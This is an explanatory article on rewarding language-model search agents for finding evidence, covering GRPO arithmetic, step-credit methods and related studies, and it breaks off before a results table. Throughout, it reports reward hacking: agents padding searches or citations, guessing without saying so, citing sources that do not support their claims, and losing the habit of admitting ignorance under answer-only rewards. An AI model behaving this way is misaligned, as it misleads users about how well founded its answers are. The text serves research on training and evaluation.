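# Rewarding language-model agents for seeking evidence instead of for giving answers

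## What does it mean to reward evidence-seeking instead of answers?

A language-model agent is a language model that works in several turns and can call tools, such as a search engine, before it answers. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For agents that search the web or check facts, the score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. Rewarding evidence-seeking means also scoring whether the agent looked for relevant evidence, checked it, and based its answer on it.

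### How an agent earns a reward

A language model by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that responds to tool calls, which are requests the model writes between certain markers. If the request is a search query, the program runs it and adds the results to the text the model reads next. For example, the prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of credit for retrieval, instructs the model to reason whenever new information arrives, then either write another query or, if it needs nothing more, put a bare answer in a marked field. The program stops the agent after four turns. Unlike ordinary text, a tool call has effects outside the conversation. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes such actions as fetching new information or changing the environment.

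An attempt is one complete run at a question, from the first turn to the final answer. Papers call it a rollout or a trajectory. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to single actions, gives a typical range of 10 to more than 100 turns per attempt.

The policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. The agent samples its actions from these probabilities, so on the same question it may search three times in one attempt and answer immediately in the next. A reward is a number that the scoring program gives to an attempt or to a step within it, and training makes the actions that received higher rewards more likely. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, samples several attempts at one question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

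An answer reward, which papers call an outcome reward, depends only on whether the final answer is right. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), a paper on training search and answering separately, describes the usual version, exact match. A program puts the answer in lower case, strips the punctuation and compares the result with a list of accepted answers. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This takes little compute, and nobody has to read the attempt.

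A process reward scores what the agent does to reach its answer, either step by step or once for the whole attempt. An evidence reward is a process reward for finding, checking or using evidence. For example, an agent might get a fraction of a point for each search that returns a page with a needed fact. Evidence rewards are much harder to compute than exact match because there is no list of accepted searches to compare the agent's searches with.

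### Four attempts at one question

Suppose someone asks which of two (invented) bridges opened first, the Alder Bridge or the Corran Bridge. No single page gives both dates. One page gives 1931 as the year the Alder Bridge opened. Another records that the Corran Bridge opened in 1928 and that engineers rebuilt it in 1946. The right answer is the Corran Bridge, and an agent needs both pages to establish it. Four attempts might go like this:

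| Attempt | What the agent does | Final answer | Answer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searches three times, finds both pages, reads both dates correctly | Corran (right) | 1 |
| B | Does not search; guesses | Corran (right) | 1 |
| C | Searches three times, finds both pages, mistakes the rebuilding date for the opening date | Alder (wrong) | 0 |
| D | Runs five near-identical searches, finds neither page, cites results it never uses | Alder (wrong) | 0 |

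A user would want the agent to repeat what it did in A and most of what it did in C, where the searches were good and the only fault was one misread date. Nothing in D is worth repeating. B is worth very little, because the same behaviour would be right on about fifty of a hundred similar questions, and the user couldn't tell which fifty.

The answer reward sorts the attempts differently because the exact-match program checks only the final string. A and B end in the same string, so training reinforces B's decision not to search as strongly as A's research. C and D also end in the same string, so training discourages C's three useful searches along with D's five useless ones. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) criticize answer rewards in general for this in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, and they call an agent reliable only when its answers are both correct and backed by sufficient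 evidence. In their experiments with visual puzzles, between 8% and 34% of the answers that agents gave with sufficient evidence were wrong, as in C, depending on the training method and the test.

The example stipulates that B guessed, but in a real training run we couldn't tell from the record. Models remember a great deal from their original training, and an agent that *knows* when the Corran Bridge opened would leave exactly the same record as one that guesses. *Search-G1* (2026), a method for training agents to search selectively, starts from the observation that a correct answer doesn't show whether the agent needed to search or whether it relied on what it found. A reward that punished every answer given without a search would punish knowledge as well as luck, so *Search-G1* rewards direct answers where the model can manage without searching.

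Even attempts that look like A can rest on very different evidence. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe four attempts that all give the correct answer, 1945, and earn full reward. One cites two independent sources. Another cites three pages that all derive from the same original. In the other two, the agent retrieved conflicting evidence and either ignored it or cited it as support. The researchers also examined 256 attempts by Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed an automatic check of the answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to one source, so counting citations would not fix the problem.

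### Proxies and reward hacking

No program can directly measure whether an answer is well researched, so the designer has to pick a proxy, a measurable stand-in. Some obvious proxies work badly on the bridge question. Rewarding each search ranks D first, because it made five searches. Rewarding each citation also favours D over an attempt that cites only the two pages it needed. An agent trained on either proxy would have a strong incentive to produce more attempts like D. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure.

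Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy reward is hackable, relative to a true reward and a set of policies the agent could follow, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a three-room house whose owner values each clean room equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen earns 0. The owner would prefer the two clean rooms, so this proxy is hackable. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans in the opposite order from the owner, so the proxy is unhackable. Leaving something out of the reward is therefore sometimes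 harmless, but the designer can't assume that it is.

In general, if the agent may follow any policy, including ones that choose at random between actions, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only when one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. But this definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any possible change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, even a change that training might never find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more forgiving test, which takes an existing policy as its baseline (in one case, typical human driving). It counts a proxy as hackable only if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline. This test is probably more useful to a designer of evidence rewards, since nobody expects a perfect proxy and the practical worry is ending up worse than before.

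Exact match is also a proxy, and an agent can game it. Say there are a hundred two-way questions like the one about the bridges, and the search engine can settle only forty of them. A careful agent answers those forty correctly and admits that it cannot settle the other sixty, so exact match gives it 40 points. An agent that never searches and always guesses gets about 50. A user who cannot check the answers would surely prefer the careful agent, but exact match ranks it lower. An agent that researches what it can and guesses the rest without saying so gets the highest score, about 70.

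*EchoSpec* (2026), a study of how search agents weigh repeated claims against primary evidence, reports this kind of drift. Exact match scores both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance as zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Search-R1, a method that rewards the final answer, and tested it on questions whose supporting evidence they had deleted. Before training, the model declined to answer 47% of them. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14% across three runs.

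### Where the idea came from

Early work had models collect evidence mainly to help human raters judge their answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages from the current page. The model collected these quotations as references, then wrote its answer from them. People compared pairs of answers with their references, and a reward model (a second network trained to predict those preferences) scored each attempt at its end. Nakano and colleagues required references because judging whether sources support a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true. Raters preferred the best model's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. That model used no reinforcement learning; it generated 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest.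 Nakano and colleagues also warned that judging answers by their references gives models an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that had to back its claims with word-for-word quotations from pages returned by Google Search. Raters judged separately whether an answer was plausible (a sensible reply to the question) and whether it was supported (the quoted evidence alone would convince a reader of the whole answer). Answers met both standards 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that called for an explanation. When the system declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%. Menick and colleagues stressed that a supported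 answer can still be false, because the page may be wrong or the quotation misleading.

The broader case for judging how a system works instead of its results came from the research organisation Ought, whose *The spectrum* (2022) gives two reasons for it. First, good outcome data for tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy advice may take decades to arrive or never arrive, while people can still judge whether each step of the reasoning is sound. The second reason is safety, because a system that never trains on an outcome measure has no outcome measure to game. Ought placed WebGPT between judging the process and judging the results, because the model learned whichever search strategies led to highly rated answers. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and notes that since January 2025 it has also been called MONA,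 for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ought's safety argument applies only partly to the agents discussed here. If a developer adds an evidence reward and keeps the answer reward, the agent can still game an outcome measure. It can also game the evidence reward, which is usually computed by a program or another model rather than by a person who understands the step.

The first careful comparisons were in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models on school word problems, some with feedback on the final number and some with feedback on the reasoning. Error rates on final answers were close (23.5% against 22.3% in the simplest comparison). But among solutions with the right final answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step when the model had learned from final answers alone, against 3.8%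 for the best process-based method. Both numbers are rough, because the raters disagreed a lot about what counted as a wrong step. In one solution, much like attempt B, the model wrote that there are two days in a day and still arrived at the correct number of face masks. Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to understate the problem, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number there. Bad reasoning is more likely to go unnoticed when there are few possible answers, as with a guess between two bridges, which is right half the time.

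*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI on harder problems, with about 800,000 human labels on single steps. Its step-trained reward model, choosing among many candidate solutions, picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On about 200 fresh exam questions, it picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The researchers used the reward models only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so the experiment leaves open what happens when a model is trained to earn high scores for its steps.

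### Better answers and checkable answers

In its own account of that work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, OpenAI suggested that the method might be both "more performant and more aligned", but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the results would hold outside mathematics. Researchers working on evidence rewards similarly hope that agents will give more correct answers and that whoever receives an answer can check the evidence behind it.

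The four attempts show that a correct answer and evidence for checking it are separate. A provides both. B provides a correct answer but no evidence to check. C's answer is wrong, but a user who opened its two pages would find the misread date within a minute. D's citations only appear to support its answer.

The same split appears in trained agents. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a medical search agent on final answers alone. During training, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or that the cited source did not support, also rose, from 16.5% to 31.8%. They then trained a version that earned credit for a correct answer only if the retrieved evidence supported its claims. This check, which they call a faithfulness gate, is one kind of trust gate, a rule that lets one reward count only if a more trusted condition is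 met. In this version, only 4.7% of claims were unsupported, which made the answers far easier to check. Accuracy was 75.1%, about half a point higher than with the first agent, a gain not much larger than the variation between training runs.

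## How does group-relative policy optimisation learn from rewards on search steps?

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gives each attempt an advantage, a number based on how far its reward is above or below its group's average. Training makes the attempt's tokens (the words and word pieces a model writes one at a time) more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Because the advantage depends only on comparisons within the group, a reward for searching can have a much larger or smaller effect than its size suggests.

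### From rewards to an update

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper form of an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect, and it reinforces whatever beats the prediction. GRPO uses the group's average reward in place of the prediction, so it doesn't need the second network. One round of training on a question goes like this:

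1. The policy makes G attempts at the question. The DeepSeekMath researchers sampled 64 answers to each maths problem, while studies of agents often use eight attempts.
2. A program or a reward model gives each attempt a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards are spread. The result is the attempt's advantage.
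4. The program assigns that advantage to every token in the attempt and adjusts the policy.

In symbols, the advantage of attempt *i* with reward $R_i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Two terms keep the adjustment small. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the adjusted policy divided by its probability when the agent sampled it. For each token, training maximises

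$$\min\big(\rho\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once the token is 20% more likely than before, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once the token is 20% less likely. The other term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model that training started from. Some later papers, including *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a tool-using maths agent, and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), drop this penalty to encourage exploration.

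An agent's attempt also contains text that the agent did not write. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the tokens returned by tools out of the update, so that training adjusts only the agent's reasoning, tool calls and answers. The policy assigns a probability to every token in the record, including the words on the retrieved pages. If training reinforced those words in attempt A on the bridge question, the agent would become more likely to write "the Alder Bridge opened in 1931" itself, and so to invent search results. In attempt C, training would discourage the same sentence, although the search engine returned identical text both times. When these tokens are left out of the update, the agent still reads the pages, and its next words still depend on them.

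### Scoring the four attempts

Here are the four attempts scored first on their answers alone, then with a bonus of 0.1 for each search call. The last column gives the second set of advantages without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Answer reward | Advantage | Reward with search bonus | Advantage with bonus | With bonus, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: three good searches, right | 1 | +1 | 1.3 | +1.33 | +0.525 |
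| B: no search, lucky guess | 1 | +1 | 1.0 | +0.57 | +0.225 |
| C: three good searches, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | −0.475 |
| D: five useless searches, wrong | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.275 |

The answer rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so every advantage is +1 or −1. B's guess therefore gets the same +1 as A's research, and C's searches get the same −1 as D's.

The search bonus partly fixes this, since A now does better than B. But D also does better than C, because five useless searches earn more than three good ones, so among failed attempts training pushes the agent towards padding. C's advantage even falls from −1 to −1.20, despite its bonus of 0.3. The bonuses raised the group's average reward by almost as much, so C is still nearly as far below the average as before. They also narrowed the spread of rewards, and dividing C's distance from the average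 by a smaller spread gives a more negative advantage.

### Groups with equal rewards and groups with tiny bonuses

If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, every distance from the mean is zero. All the advantages are then zero and the group teaches nothing. (The standard deviation is zero too, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *AgentMath* does.)

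Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026) call them silent in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*, a group of G attempts is silent with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. When the policy gets a question right 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. Across 215,608 problems in Big-Math, a maths dataset, Bay and Yearick put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight.

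Evidence rewards could make many of these groups useful, since attempts that all fail may still differ in how well they searched. But the formula has an awkward property here. Suppose all four answers are wrong and two attempts earn a bonus *b*. The rewards are *b*, *b*, 0 and 0, with a mean of *b*/2. Every reward lies *b*/2 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also *b*/2, and the advantages are

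$$\frac{b - b/2}{b/2} = +1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0 - b/2}{b/2} = -1$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so a bonus of 0.001 reinforces the two attempts as strongly as a bonus of 1 would, or as a reward for two right answers in a group of four would. More generally, multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the advantages unchanged. The small constant in the denominator matters only when the bonus is close to it in size. If the constant is one millionth, a bonus of 0.001 still gives advantages of about ±0.998.

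In groups where some answers are right and others wrong, a very small search bonus does little except break ties, as its designer probably expects. With 0.001 per search, the bridge attempts have advantages within about 0.003 of +1 and −1. In a group where every answer is wrong, only the bonus distinguishes the attempts, and its weight does not affect their advantages.

So what the bonus measures matters far more than its size. In a group with two attempts like C and two like D, a bonus per search gives the D-like attempts an advantage of +1 and the C-like attempts −1, while a bonus per needed page found reverses these. The effect can be stronger in larger groups. If only one of eight failed attempts earns a bonus, its advantage is about +2.65, compared with +1 for a right answer in an evenly split group. The same reasoning applies when every answer is right. This helps if the bonus separates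 research from guessing, but hurts if it penalises an agent for what it already knows.

One solution is to discard these groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which keeps a group only if it contains both right and wrong answers. For a search agent, this would prevent a tiny bonus from dominating, but it would also discard good searches like C's whenever the whole group failed. A trust gate that gave the bonus only when the answer was right would have much the same effect on these groups.

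### Dropping the division by the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the group with rewards *b*, *b*, 0 and 0, the advantages become +*b*/2 and −*b*/2. A bonus of 0.01 gives advantages of ±0.005, compared with ±0.5 for right and wrong answers in an evenly split group, so its effect is again proportional to its size. Dropping the division doesn't fix a bad measure, though, and D still beats C in the last column of the table.

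The paper's own reason for the change was that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, illustrates this with a group split 7–1, which has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it inflates the advantages. The guide concludes that GRPO puts the most emphasis on questions whose outcomes are nearly all the same.

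In a group split 7–1, the odd attempt's advantage is 2.65 in size, but that is misleading about the group as a whole because the other seven advantages are only 0.38 in size. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update from a group equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that points from the wrong attempts towards the right ones. An even split therefore has the largest multiplier, 0.5, compared with 0.33 for a 7–1 split. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the standard deviation squared, which is 0.25 for an even split and 0.11 for a 7–1 split. The division therefore gives lopsided groups more relative weight, though still less than even ones.

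Dr. GRPO also changes how length affects the update. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, so the longer a wrong attempt is, the less each token is penalised. An agent that fails after five searches would be penalised less per token than one that fails after two. In maths experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while preserving accuracy.

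Experiments on the division itself give mixed results:

- *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training tricks for reasoning models, found that removing it helped when nearly all rewards were alike and made little difference otherwise.
- On Countdown, a number puzzle, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) found that keeping it generally hurt final performance.
- In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), removing it raised scores for how faithfully a model expresses its uncertainty by 0.06 on average.
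- In the controlled training run by Bay and Yearick, standard GRPO improved the hardest questions while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

None of these experiments added a small evidence bonus to an answer reward, the case where the difference should be largest according to the algebra. Designers who use such a bonus are probably safer dropping the division by default, because the bonus then has roughly the influence its weight implies.

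### Credit for single steps

Each advantage applies to a whole attempt, so if C has an advantage of −1, each of its three good searches also gets −1. Several methods try to give each step its own credit.

*DeepSeekMath* already included a version of group-relative policy optimisation that uses rewards on individual steps. A reward model scores each step of each attempt, and the program normalises all the step scores in the group together. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step onward. Suppose that in A and C the first search returns the Alder page, the second returns nothing useful and the third returns the Corran page. Each search scores 1 if it finds a needed page and 0 otherwise. Ignoring the answers, the group contains eleven searches, four of them successful. A successful search normalises to +1.32 and an unsuccessful one to −0.76, so the tokens of the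 first search in both A and C get an advantage of 1.32 − 0.76 + 1.32, or about +1.89.

C's searches now get the same credit as A's, as they should. D's five searches were nearly identical, but the first gets −3.78 and the last gets −0.76 because the first search's sum also includes the penalties for the four failures after it. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, which used a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two maths benchmarks, scoring each step worked better than scoring only whole solutions.

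Another approach attaches a reward to the tokens of one turn and compares turns directly. *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, MT-GRPO. It samples several possible actions at the same point in an attempt and rewards each one, for example for running a valid search or returning text that contains the answer. It then normalises these rewards within that turn and combines them with the advantage from the final answer. This makes the comparison fair, but it requires extra sampling at every turn. Rewarding text that contains the answer can also credit unhelpful pages. On the bridge question, any page that mentions the Corran Bridge would earn this reward, even if it gives no opening date. Single turns can also receive information-gain rewards, which measure how much a turn raises the probability of the right answer.

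### Comparing steps taken from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the extra sampling by comparing actions from states that several attempts happened to reach. Once a group of attempts is finished, their method, GiGPO, collects all the actions taken from the same state, such as the same page of a shop's website. For each action, it adds up the rewards that followed, counting later rewards for less. It normalises these totals across the actions from that state to get a step advantage, which it adds to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

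In one GiGPO example, two attempts reach the same page of search results. In the first, the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and succeeds. In the second, it moves to the next page and fails. GiGPO ranks clicking the right item first, clicking the wrong item second and moving to the next page last.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 72.8% under GRPO to 86.7% under GiGPO on ALFWorld, and from 56.8% to 65.0% on WebShop. The new calculations added about half a second to a six-minute training round. Without the division by the standard deviation, GiGPO did slightly better on WebShop (67.4%) and about the same on ALFWorld (86.1%).

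GiGPO is harder to use with search agents because it relies on states that recur across attempts. More than 65% of the states in ALFWorld recurred, but a search agent rarely reads exactly the same text in the same order in two attempts. When no states repeat, GiGPO reduces to ordinary GRPO.

Comparing steps also can't make up for a reward that scores only answers, and it can favour guessing even more than GRPO does. All four bridge attempts start from the same state, in which the agent has read only the question, so GiGPO compares their first steps. With an answer reward and a discount of 0.95 per step, A's first search is worth 0.95³, or about 0.86, because the reward arrives three steps later. B's immediate guess is worth 1. GiGPO would therefore give the guess a step advantage of +1.15 and A's search only +0.84.

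EG-GRPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, changes both the reward and the definition of a state. Developers often build training questions for search agents from chains of known facts and then discard the chains. Luo and colleagues keep them as a list of claims that an agent needs to establish. After each attempt, a language model finds the earliest turn at which the retrieved text supports each claim. A turn receives a share of the reward for each newly supported claim, so finding the same fact again adds no reward. The state is the set of claims supported so far, so two attempts can be in the same state even if they read different pages.

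The method compares steps taken when the agent has exactly the same claims. If there are too few such steps, it compares steps taken with the same number of claims, and if there are still too few, it compares all steps on the question. It then adds half the resulting step advantage to the answer advantage.

The bridge question needs two claims, one for each opening date. Among the searches made before any claim was found, A's and C's first searches each led to both claims, and D's five searches led to neither. Comparing just these seven searches gives a search advantage of +1.58 for A's and C's and −0.63 for each of D's. Adding half of this to the answer advantage gives totals of about +1.79 for A's first search, −0.21 for C's and −1.32 for each of D's. Training still discourages C's search slightly, but far less than D's. B's guess still gets +1 for a right answer, so the method reduces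 the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it.

Luo and colleagues tested EG-GRPO on five sets of hard web-search questions. Its average accuracy was 4.96 points higher than GRPO's with a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.64 points higher with a 30-billion-parameter one. The largest gain was on GAIA, a test of general assistants, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 45.9%. During training, the number of tool calls fell sharply under GRPO but more gradually under EG-GRPO, whose agents also found a growing share of the needed claims. GiGPO did worse than GRPO on two of the five tests at both model sizes, which is consistent with the difficulty of matching search states.

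Matching states seems to account for little of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues compared all steps on a question regardless of state, the smaller model's average was still about 4.3 points above GRPO's. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding newly found claims. The weight given to the step advantage mattered more than the matching did. GAIA accuracy was 45.9% when the step advantage counted for half and 37.2% when it counted in full.

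### Good searches inside failed attempts

Negative advantages are a particular problem for search agents, because one late mistake can make an attempt fail and so penalise the good searches that came before it. To estimate how often this happens, Wu and colleagues collected the documents that successful attempts had retrieved for each question, then counted a penalised search as probably correct if all its documents were in that collection. By this measure, 43.97% of the penalised intermediate steps of a 7-billion-parameter model were probably correct. The problem was more common in early turns, which have more later turns where a mistake can happen.

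This test is imperfect, since a successful attempt may also retrieve irrelevant pages. But the researchers read 100 steps that passed it and judged 89 helpful. A second judge, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, rated 83% of passing steps helpful, compared with 17% of steps that shared no documents with a successful attempt.

CalibAdv shrinks each negative step advantage toward zero in proportion to the share of the step's documents that successful attempts also found. If C's searches returned the same documents as A's, their advantage would rise from −1 to 0, while D's would stay at −1. CalibAdv doesn't make this adjustment for steps that closely resemble earlier ones, to stop agents from exploiting it by repeating queries.

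Wu and colleagues also link negative advantages to a more severe failure, in which models trained to search begin to write garbled text. Unlike raising the probability of a good sentence, lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't specify what the model should write instead. If penalties dominate for long enough, training may push the model away from fluent text in general. In their experiments, penalties outweighed reinforcement for nearly all of training. CalibAdv therefore also scales up the positive advantages on final answers until they match the negative ones in total size.

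Across seven question-answering tests, the average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 49.15 under standard GRPO to 56.70 with the document check. Part of that gain comes from stability, because the standard run collapsed after 58 of 205 steps and its score comes from a version saved before that point. Halving all negative step advantages without checking any documents gave 55.1, so most of the improvement seems possible without identifying which searches were good. The document check added another 1.6 points. Penalties are still useful, because when Wu and colleagues made positive advantages outweigh negative ones, the agent explored less and reached lower rewards.

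### When step credit rests on too few attempts

Dividing credit among steps leaves less evidence for judging each one. Eight attempts may give a reasonable estimate of how hard a question is, but perhaps only one of them took a particular action at a particular point. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which eight attempts reached the same state. Seven took the same action, and six of those succeeded. The eighth took a different action and also succeeded.

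GiGPO compares the eight outcomes and, ignoring discounting, gives each success an advantage of about +0.38 and the one failure −2.65. The common action's seven advantages include the failure and average −0.05, so training mildly discourages that action. It reinforces the rare action based on a single success that may have been luck. In the ALFWorld runs, the share of states where one action was sampled repeatedly while others might have been sampled only once grew from 9% to 28% during training. As a policy improves, it takes one action most of the time and tries the alternatives only occasionally.

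Li and colleagues propose Evidence-Calibrated Policy Optimization (ECPO), which makes two corrections to GiGPO. It shifts each action's average result towards the average for the state, more strongly when there are fewer samples. It also gives step credit less weight at states where the choice of action explains little of the variation in results.

In the ECPO example, the two corrections depend on each other. The first lowers the rare action's average from 1 to about 0.92, against 0.86 for the common action. But ECPO then divides by the standard deviation *between actions*, which is now very small, so the rare action's advantage is +1.34. The division cancels out the size of the gap, which is also why a tiny bonus counts in full. The second correction offsets this by giving the state a weight of only about 0.02. However, the experiments also set an optional minimum weight of 0.5 for states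 that pass some basic checks. Where that minimum applied, the rare action would get about +0.67, more than GiGPO gives it.

Other states evidently behave better, since the first correction reduced the spread of step advantages by 28% to 40% during training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO's success rate was 92.7% on ALFWorld and 71.9% on WebShop, compared with 87.5% and 64.6% in Li and colleagues' own runs of GiGPO. *Gated-BEPO* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached similar figures (93.2% and 74.0%) with a simpler rule for when to trust step credit. It uses step credit only at states from which the attempts went on to at least two different next states, and relies on the whole attempt's advantage everywhere else. It also estimates the value of each state differently, so the rule may not fully explain the results.

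Sampling more attempts is the more direct remedy, but it takes more compute. On ALFWorld, GiGPO's success rate rose from 71.9% with four attempts per group to 90.6% with ten. ECPO beat GiGPO by 3.9 to 5.2 points at each group size that Li and colleagues tried. Its gains were smaller and less consistent on questions that require a search engine. Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 44.1% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but fell slightly on two of the other six question sets. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to shorter attempts, in which repeated states and noisy step credit are less common.

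## Does rewarding only the answer already teach an agent to search well?

Rewarding only the answer often teaches an agent to search well, at least on short questions where finding the right page makes a right answer much more likely. On longer questions, an agent can sometimes reach the answer while skipping most of the checks, and answer rewards can then teach it to skip them. Adding a reward for evidence may not fix this, since some simple versions have made agents worse.

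### How an answer reward can teach searching

An answer reward favours useful searches, even though it never scores them directly, because agents that find the right page answer correctly more often. Suppose an agent is asked an open question about the invented bridges, such as the year engineers rebuilt the Corran Bridge, and is right 2% of the time without searching and 90% of the time after a good search. If half the attempts in a group include a good search and the rest don't search, the searching attempts score on average 0.44 above the group's mean, so training reinforces searching. Training will still discourage some good searches, as in attempt C, but over thousands of questions, good searches turn up in far more right attempts than wrong ones.

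This effect is smaller when the answer is easier to guess. On the original question of which bridge opened first, a guess is right half the time, and the searching attempts score only 0.20 above the mean. Training still favours searching, but it also reinforces every lucky guess.

Rewarding only the answer also gives the agent less to exploit. The agent can game exact match by guessing, but any further reward adds another way to score well without doing better work.

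*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds more reasons for rewarding only answers. DeepSeek used GRPO to train an early version, R1-Zero, on maths, coding and logic problems, and rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. R1-Zero's accuracy on a maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers didn't constrain its reasoning because they suspected that human-designed patterns would limit what it could discover.

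They also tried process reward models, which are networks trained to score single steps, and ran into three problems. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Its correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And they concluded that a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining the reward model to counter this takes more compute and complicates training.

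The first two problems are milder for search agents, because a query and its results form a natural step, and a designer who knows which facts a question needs can check whether the results contain them. The third problem remains wherever a language model does the scoring. DeepSeek's researchers found process reward models good at ranking finished answers, and they stressed that their failures did not show that the approach cannot work.

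### Search-R1 and a retrieval bonus that did not help

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to search, and later studies often use its method as a baseline. The prompt specifies how the model should mark its reasoning, queries and answer, but includes no advice on search strategy. The search engine returns three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the only reward is for an exact match with the correct answer. The researchers trained the model on two sets of questions and tested it on those two and five others.

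Their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% exact match. A model of the same size that retrieved passages once, without this training, scored 30.4%. Another, trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions but without a search engine, scored 27.6%. The number of searches per question rose during training, although nothing rewarded the searches themselves. These results come from training with PPO. GRPO learned faster, but its rewards collapsed in long runs, and the best 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 39.6%.

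*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested how far the answer reward adapts an agent's searching to the quality of its search engine. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With a weak keyword engine, the agent searched more and more often to make up for poor results, and with a strong engine it settled on a moderate number of searches. A fixed bonus per search would have rewarded the first agent for continuing to search, even though it got only random passages.

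The same study then added a reward for retrieval. A right answer in the correct format still earned 1. A wrong answer in the correct format earned an extra 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained the right answer as a string of text. The idea was to give some credit for good queries when the agent failed at the last step, as in attempt C. The average exact-match scores, in per cent, were:

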